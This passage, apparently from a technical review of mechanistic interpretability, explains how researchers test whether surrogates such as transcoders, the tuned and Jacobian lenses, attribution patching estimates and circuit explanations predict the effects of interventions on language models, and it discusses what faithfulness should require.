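According to the paper's main text, removing the neuron features lowered accuracy to 30.6 per cent, but the detailed results give that figure for removing all 87 features. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the 24 that are not neuron features as artefacts of incomplete training, because removing them alone made no difference. But removing them along with the 63 neuron features lowered accuracy by 45 percentage points more than removing the 63 alone. The two groups may carry overlapping parts of the same signal, in which case losing the 24 would matter only when the 63 are also missing.

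The ablation confirms that the transcoder found vectors the original model needs for addition. It does not measure intervention error, because the researchers changed only the original model.

### Two output tests that disagree

With its learned linear correction, the pruned MLP beat transcoders on the model's final predictions but lost on reconstructing the layer's output, as described earlier. The two tests can disagree because they compare outputs at different places. A small error e in a layer's output changes the model's final output by about

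J_later · e

where J_later is the Jacobian of all the later layers. The test on final predictions therefore weights each part of the error by how much the later layers respond to it, while the reconstruction test counts all parts equally.

Suppose a layer's output is (10, 1) and the later layers use only the second number. A surrogate that gives (10, 0) has a squared error of 1 but loses everything the prediction depends on. A surrogate that gives (7, 1) has a squared error of 9 but leaves the prediction unchanged.

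Shabalin and Piotrowski found signs of this in real models. Adding more terms to the correction lowered the reconstruction error but barely affected the final predictions. The comparison with transcoders is not quite even, because the correction was trained on both the layer's output and the model's final predictions, whereas standard transcoders are trained only on the layer's output. Without any correction, the pruned MLP did badly on both tests.

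### Two linear stand-ins for the later layers

J_later also matters to researchers who want to read a model's intermediate state. The final layer's residual stream passes through a fixed matrix, the unembedding, which turns it into a score for every token. The "logit lens", introduced in 2020, applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. It often gives nonsense in early layers. Two later methods replace the skipped layers with a linear surrogate, one fitted to outputs and the other taken from derivatives.

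Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, fit the surrogate to outputs. For each layer, they learn a matrix A and a constant vector b, and apply the logit lens to

A h + b

where h is the residual stream at one token. Training minimises the KL divergence between the resulting prediction and the model's own. This is distillation with a very simple student that sees only the intermediate state.

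The Jacobian lens comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It applies the unembedding to J h, where

J = average of ∂(final residual stream at the same or a later token)/∂h

over all positions in 1,000 passages of text. There is no loss to minimise, but the result is the same as that of derivative matching. Of all fixed matrices, the average Jacobian has the smallest average squared distance from the individual Jacobians.

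For a local explanation with Gaussian noise, output matching and derivative matching gave the same slope. They can differ here because nobody adds independent noise to h. In ordinary text, h varies together with activations at other tokens, which also affect the output. Suppose the output is h + c, where c comes from other tokens and usually equals h because both reflect the same fact. Output matching gives h a slope of 2, which predicts the output perfectly whenever c equals h. But if a researcher raises h by 1 without changing c, the output rises by only 1, as the derivative predicts.

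The two lenses behave differently in practice. On a question that required the model to think of Mars before answering "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the network. Gurnee and colleagues also found that A was practically the identity matrix in the first third of the network, so the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens there came from b, which is the same for every input. Fitting outputs had therefore improved the predictions without capturing anything new about how the output depends on h.

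### What the lenses predict about interventions

In one of two tests of the tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in h whose erasure changed the lens's output most, then erased the same directions in the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a small open model, the sizes of the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model.

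This compares only the sizes of the effects, so in a second test they compared the changes themselves. They replaced the values of the ten most influential directions with values from another text, then measured the cosine similarity between the resulting changes in the lens's prediction and in the model's. This is close to measuring intervention error, except that cosine similarity ignores size. In Pythia 160M, the agreement was better in later layers, and somewhat better at every layer for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

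The tuned lens passed its causal tests, but those tests were done before the Jacobian lens existed. Gurnee and colleagues later compared all three lenses on Claude models, using prompts with a known intermediate step that appeared in neither the question nor the answer.

| Test | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model's next token | Best of the three at every layer | Worst of the three through most of the network |
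| Showing the intermediate step | Behind both other lenses overall | Best on all six kinds of prompt |
| Erasing the intermediate's direction in the model, on multi-step questions | About half as much effect on the output | About twice as much effect on the output |
| Swapping one intermediate for another in the model | Changes the answer less often | Changes the answer most often, in all three models tested |

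The lens with the least accurate outputs therefore best identified the directions the model uses.

One of the swap tests used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The Jacobian lens gives each token a direction, the one that on average does most to make the model say that token. When the researchers exchanged the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These swaps took effect at earlier layers than direct swaps of the answers, which is evidence that the "ant" direction does not simply encode "6".

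These successes go beyond what the surrogate itself predicts. The Jacobian lens predicts only that adding the "ant" direction makes the word "ant" more likely, now or later. The model's later layers supplied the step from ants to the number six. The swaps therefore show that the lens finds directions the model uses, but they don't show how accurately the matrix J predicts the size and direction of a change in the output.

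Another experiment shows that the lens can display a concept that plays no part in the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages in different languages and swapped the direction for each passage's language with the direction for another language. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model answered "French" when asked for the passage's language and "Victor Hugo" when asked for a famous author in that language. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" had appeared in the lens about equally often in both cases, so a researcher would have had to intervene to tell whether the model was relying on it.

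An average over 1,000 passages may also be wrong about a particular passage, for the same reason that SmoothGrad can be wrong about a particular step. The averaging is deliberate, because it separates what a direction generally does from its role in one context. In Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens did better than the other two when averaged over just ten passages, and more data improved it only modestly.

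Outside reactions have been mixed. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* calls the lens an imperfect approximation that should help suggest hypotheses but will produce many false positives. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the method's success did not replicate on GPT-2, which is far smaller and older than the Claude models.

A linear surrogate can do better when it has to cover only one context. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) describes surrogates with just 32 dimensions for GPT-2-large on tasks such as detecting irony and hate speech. The researchers added vectors to the model's activations at each layer and recorded how the final output shifted. The surrogates reproduced this sensitivity profile across layers almost perfectly, and agreement improved as the original model got larger. The profile is easier to match than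 a full Jacobian because it contains much less information, but it was measured by intervening on the original model.

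## Testing and training surrogates on interventions directly

Derivative matching assumes that the original's derivatives are worth copying. Even a surrogate's perfectly matched Jacobian predicts the effect of an intervention only as well as the original's Jacobian does. Researchers can measure this limit without building a surrogate by changing an activation in a network, rerunning the network, and comparing the result with the effect predicted from its gradient.

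### Activation patching and its shortcut

Activation patching is the standard way to intervene on a model's components. Suppose a language model correctly completes "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to" with "Jessica". A researcher runs the model on the same prompt with the two names swapped and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the original prompt again, but overwrites one component's activation with the saved value. The component might be a neuron, a whole MLP or an attention head (one of several units that work in parallel in an attention layer). If the model's preference for "Jessica" falls, the component helps produce that answer.

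Each component needs its own run, and there can be billions of them. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient. If M(a) is the output of interest as a function of the activation a, and the patch changes a by δ, then

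measured effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimated effect = ∇M(a) · δ

A single backward pass gives ∇M for every component. The difference between the two effects is the intervention error of a linear surrogate whose value and slope are exact at a.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared estimated and measured effects on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about Jessica. The table shows the correlations.

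| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.753 | 0.979 | 0.195 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.671 | 0.961 | 0.551 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.740 | 0.461 | 0.006 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.728 | 0.981 | 0.507 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.695 | 0.879 | 0.501 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.684 | 0.933 | 0.717 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.230 | 0.395 | 0.471 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.391 | 0.942 | 0.910 |

The gradient predicts the effect of overwriting attention outputs well in six of the eight models, but its predictions for the residual stream are mediocre or poor in all eight. This may be partly because overwriting the residual stream replaces everything the model has computed about a token so far, while an attention layer's output is only one contribution to that stream. For MLP outputs, the gradient's predictions range from very good in Gemma 2 2B to useless in GPT-2 large.

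A correlation, like a cosine similarity, ignores errors of scale. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors directly for the five components with the largest true effects. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error was between 7 and 69 per cent of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, an attention head that detects repeated words had the seventh-largest effect on the name task, but the gradient understated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th.

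### Why the gradient fails, and some repairs

To second order, the error is ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M at a. This is the curvature term from the earlier bound, applied to the original alone. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature of the patched component, such as the bend in a neuron's activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it. When they corrected the estimates with the local curvature, the errors exceeded 750 per cent.

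Attention is one place where gradients can misestimate the effect of a patch. An attention head compares a "query" from one token with "keys" from other tokens, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. With two tokens, the weight on one is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the difference between the scores. At s = 6 the weight is 0.998 and its slope is only 0.0025, because the softmax is saturated. If a patch moves s to −6, extrapolating from the slope gives a fall of 0.03 in the weight, but the actual fall is 0.995. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recalculating the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and using the gradient only for later computation. For all queries and keys together, this takes less computation than two ordinary runs of the model.

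They also found errors due to cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10 per cent, the estimate is 0.05, and a researcher might ignore the component. Their remedy, GradDrop, recomputes the gradient once for each layer, each time blocking everything that passes through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Because it uses absolute values, the average doesn't show whether the component raises or lowers the output.

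Attribution patching with both changes is called AtP*. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, using the estimates only to decide which components to patch first. Patching a component reveals whether its effect was overestimated, but a researcher may never patch a component whose effect was badly underestimated. Plain attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than any alternative that did not use gradients, and the attention fix improved it further. GradDrop raised the ranking of a few neurons that plain attribution patching had placed far too low, but it helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because cancellation depends on the prompt.

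Normalisation causes a different problem, which is most serious for the residual stream. Suppose the stream is (10, 0) and a patch replaces it with (0, 10). After the model divides by the stream's length, the stream changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a change of (−1, 1). The gradient at the starting point predicts a change of (0, 1). This includes the gain in the second component but omits the loss of the first, because shortening a vector slightly does not change its direction. Dividing the patch's change to the stream, (−10, 10), by the original length of 10 gives the correct answer, (−1, 1).

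Relevance patching (RelP), developed by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, does this by treating the length as a constant during the backward pass. The idea comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining a network's predictions. For smooth activation functions, RelP replaces the slope of the curve at x with the slope of the line from the origin to that point on the curve, which correctly predicts the effect of setting x to zero.

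RelP raised the correlation for MLP outputs to at least 0.948 in seven of the eight models, including GPT-2 large, where it rose from 0.006 to 0.956. It also improved the estimates for the residual stream in every model. For attention outputs, which the gradient already predicted well in most models, the gains were usually small, and the correlation fell slightly in GPT-2 small. Correlations for Qwen2 7B stayed low, at 0.622 or below.

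RelP's coefficients differ from the model's derivatives, so they mispredict very small changes, but they predict these large ones much better. If a surrogate matched the gradient of GPT-2 large perfectly and were used as a linear predictor, it would have the same correlation of 0.006 for MLP outputs. The true Jacobian can therefore be the wrong target for interventions of this size. However, the evidence comes from one kind of prompt and from a measure that ignores scale.

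Ameisen and colleagues suspected that fixed denominators made their replacement model respond too strongly to perturbations. This seems to contradict RelP's success, probably because the interventions differ. Adding a perturbation, as Ameisen and colleagues did, lengthened the residual stream, whereas swapping in an activation from a similar prompt should leave its length about the same.

### Adding curvature, or a few real measurements

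Zhang and Wang's own fix is to add the missing term, ½ δᵀHδ, which requires one more backward pass. For large patches, they divide the path from a to a + δ into five steps and recompute the slope and curvature at each step. The table shows the average error for the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the factual task, the model has to recall a fact.

| Model and task | Gradient only | With curvature | With curvature, five steps |
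|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Pythia 410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

In Pythia 410M, a single curvature correction doubled the error on the name task, because the patch was so large that the curvature at the start did not match the curvature along the rest of the path. Using exact first and second derivatives at a point can therefore predict a patch's effect less accurately than using the first derivative alone.

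On facts, integrated gradients with ten points along the path left errors of 40.6 and 63.9 per cent, almost the same as the five-step method. This is puzzling because both methods add up slopes along the path, and an accurate sum should equal the measured effect. Either both methods miss a short, steep stretch of the path, or the estimate and the patch differ in some way unrelated to curvature.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use the gradient to estimate the effect of patching each neuron, then use real patches to correct the estimates. On a single prompt, the errors for many neurons tend to have the same sign. The researchers therefore patch a representative sample of neurons, take the median error, and add it to the estimates for the unpatched neurons. They use the remaining computing time to patch the neurons with the largest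 estimated effects. In Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative, because the results got worse in eight of nine settings when they took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates instead.

Errors also recur from one prompt to the next. On factual completion, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in the estimate of each attention head's average effect by 75 to 79 per cent. Estimating the average effects from the same patches alone, without the gradient, gave 6 to 15 times as much error as adding the learned corrections. But on the name task in Qwen2.5 7B, the corrections raised the error by 52 per cent.

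The gradient was much more reliable for individual neurons, where each patch is a small step. On a subject-verb agreement task, patching only 32 of the thousands of neurons in a layer of Gemma 2 9B reduced the total error to 1 per cent of the total effect.

### Making the same swap in two models

We can also use patching to test a surrogate, by making the same swap in it and the original, then comparing the results. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed this test, called the interchange intervention, to check whether a network follows a simple program that people can read.

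Suppose the network computes a XOR b, with inputs of 0 or 1, and the proposed program is

P = a OR b, Q = a AND b, output = P AND (NOT Q)

The researcher first decides which neurons correspond to P and which to Q. P and Q are both 0 on the input (0, 0) and both 1 on (1, 1), and the output is 0 in both cases. The researcher then runs the program on (0, 0) again but gives P its value from (1, 1). Now P = 1 and Q = 0, so the program returns 1. If the network follows the program, copying the activations of the P neurons from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 0) run should make the network return 1 too. Neither input produces a 1 on its own, so a network that only matches the program's outputs might fail this test.

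Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the program's output matches the network's. If the outputs match for every possible swap, the program is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler model with the same causal structure at the level of its own variables.

The test uses no derivatives, and the steps can be large. Each swapped value comes from a real run, so it is not extreme in itself, but there may be no input that produces it together with the other activations.

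### Training a surrogate on swaps

A test of this kind can also serve as a training loss. In *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (2021), Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues used it to distil BERT. The method has four steps:

1. Choose which parts of the student correspond to which parts of the teacher.
2. Run both models on one text and save the activations of those parts.
3. Run both models on another text, with the saved activations swapped in.
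4. Adjust the student so that its output is closer to the teacher's.

This loss was added to the usual distillation losses. The intervention error is at most the sum of the output gaps before and after the swap. Ordinary output matching reduces the gap before the swap and the new loss reduces the gap after it, so together they limit the error on the swaps used in training.

Compared with standard distillation, the extra loss improved the student's predictions of missing words in Wikipedia text and its scores on tests of language understanding, question answering and recognising names. These performance gains are only indirect evidence that the student would respond as its teacher does to a new kind of intervention.

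Choosing the corresponding parts in advance is hard. If the researcher swaps a whole layer at every position, and the later layers take no other input, the second run produces the first run's output and the new loss becomes ordinary output matching. The swap must therefore cover only part of the model's state. But smaller parts allow more possible pairings, and a chosen part of the teacher may not have a distinct function for the student to copy. Geiger and colleagues' later method, distributed alignment search, finds a pairing by gradient descent, which saves labour but gives the explanation more freedom to fit the test.

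*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) trains a surrogate without changing the original's activations. Suppose the original predicts the star rating of a restaurant review, and we want to know how much its prediction depends on what the review says about the food. One version of the surrogate reserves part of its internal state for food. It learns to match the original's output both on each review and on a rewritten version that criticises the food instead of praising it. To match the second output, the surrogate takes the first review as input, rather than the rewritten one, and receives the food part of its state from another review that criticises the food.

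A person can write the altered review, or the researcher can look for an existing one that differs mainly in the intended way. On a benchmark of restaurant reviews, these surrogates estimated the effects of such changes better than earlier explanation methods. The best surrogate was also about as accurate as the original model, so it could replace it. However, the researcher has to choose the concepts before training, so a surrogate with parts for food and service has no part to change when someone later asks about noise.

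### How many explanations pass the same test?

A perfect score would be most useful if only one explanation could achieve it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether only one could, using networks small enough to try nearly every possible explanation. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They first looked for subcircuits, meaning subsets of neurons and connections that still give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85 that were perfect. On average, each had 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. They then used interchange interventions to test only two programs for XOR. Across the two programs, 159 ways of assigning variables to neurons gave an interchange intervention accuracy of 1, and each program had at least one. Perfect agreement under these interventions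 therefore did not show which program the network followed or which neurons carried it out.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations but did not leave only one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid subcircuits.

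XOR has only four basic inputs, so it gives few chances to catch a wrong explanation. A richer task might rule out more wrong explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales needs to show why. They also suggest requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out.

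A 2026 series of posts called "Which Circuit Is It?" pursued this idea in another small XOR network. In output tests, subcircuits 34 and 44 both agreed with the full network on the basic inputs, and neither was clearly better on noisy inputs or on inputs far outside the training range. When the researchers trained the network without noise, subcircuit 44 was more robust to noise than subcircuit 47, but 47 did better outside the training range.

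*Poking and Editing the Circuits*, the third post, tried interventions on individual neurons.

| Neurons changed | Size of change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In the subcircuit | Within the normal range | 34 followed the full network slightly better than 44 |
| In the subcircuit | Far outside the normal range | Most subcircuits passed |
| Outside the subcircuit | Within the normal range | Both passed |
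| Outside the subcircuit | Far outside the normal range | Every subcircuit failed |

The second test was uninformative, probably because the network's units level off at extreme values, so all the subcircuits ended up in the same flat region. The last test seems too strict. Leaving a neuron out of an explanation implies that its ordinary variation does not matter, but almost any neuron connected to the output will change the output if someone pushes its activation far enough.

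The fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, treated each subcircuit as a single component and patched it between runs on different inputs. Several subcircuits had perfect scores on tests of whether patching them could restore or disrupt the right answer. Running the same tests on the rest of the network, which each explanation leaves out, broke the tie, and subcircuit 34 scored highest. But versions of subcircuit 34 with the same neurons and different connections between them still had identical scores.

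Test details matter in real language models too. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) identifies six ways in which these experiments vary and applies different versions to three published circuits. In more precise tests, two of the circuits, including the one for the name task, were much less faithful than earlier work had reported.

### What should faithfulness require?

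According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, behavioural tests cannot distinguish between two mechanisms that always give the same outputs in those tests. Both score as equally faithful, even if one has no counterpart inside the original. On this view, a transcoder that has passed only an output test is good evidence about what the original will output, but no evidence about how the original produces that output.

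People disagree about whether that matters. In an online discussion of the toy network in which a cross-layer transcoder skips a step, one reader argued that unfaithfulness is a problem only if it leads to wrong predictions off-distribution, and suggested testing the network on inputs other than 1 and −1. Lange replied that two mechanisms can give the same output for every input and still differ. For example, one model might compute x times y by adding up y copies of x, while another uses the method children learn at school. An explanation that described the wrong method would be unfaithful even if it predicted every output correctly.

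The toy network shows how hard it could be to detect a shortcut with the reader's test. One version of the shortcut adds up four features, which are ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) and the three others obtained by reversing the sign of a − b, of c − d, or of both. When all the inputs are between −1 and 1, including fractions, the sum exactly equals the output of the real two-step circuit. The two differ only outside that range. With a = b = 1, c = 2 and d = −1, for instance, the real circuit returns 1 and the shortcut returns 0. Erasing an intermediate result, as in the earlier example, exposes the shortcut without unusual inputs.

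The disagreement is therefore partly about which interventions people will make. If they will change only the inputs, and only within that range, the shortcut is as good as the real circuit. But it would mislead someone who wanted to edit an intermediate result or monitor it for signs of trouble. Lange also thinks a transcoder should teach us how the original solved its task. That purpose involves no intervention, and someone who wants only correct predictions doesn't share it.

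*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* uses an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku to illustrate a stronger standard. When the model was asked to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, an attribution graph showed a feature for Texas becoming active before the answer, "Austin". The researchers replaced that feature with one for California, and the original model answered "Sacramento", as predicted. The prediction would probably have failed if the graph had been wrong about the feature's role. However, both features came from the transcoder. The experiment shows that changing the original model in those directions has the predicted effect on its answer, but the model's own computation might not be divided into the same features.
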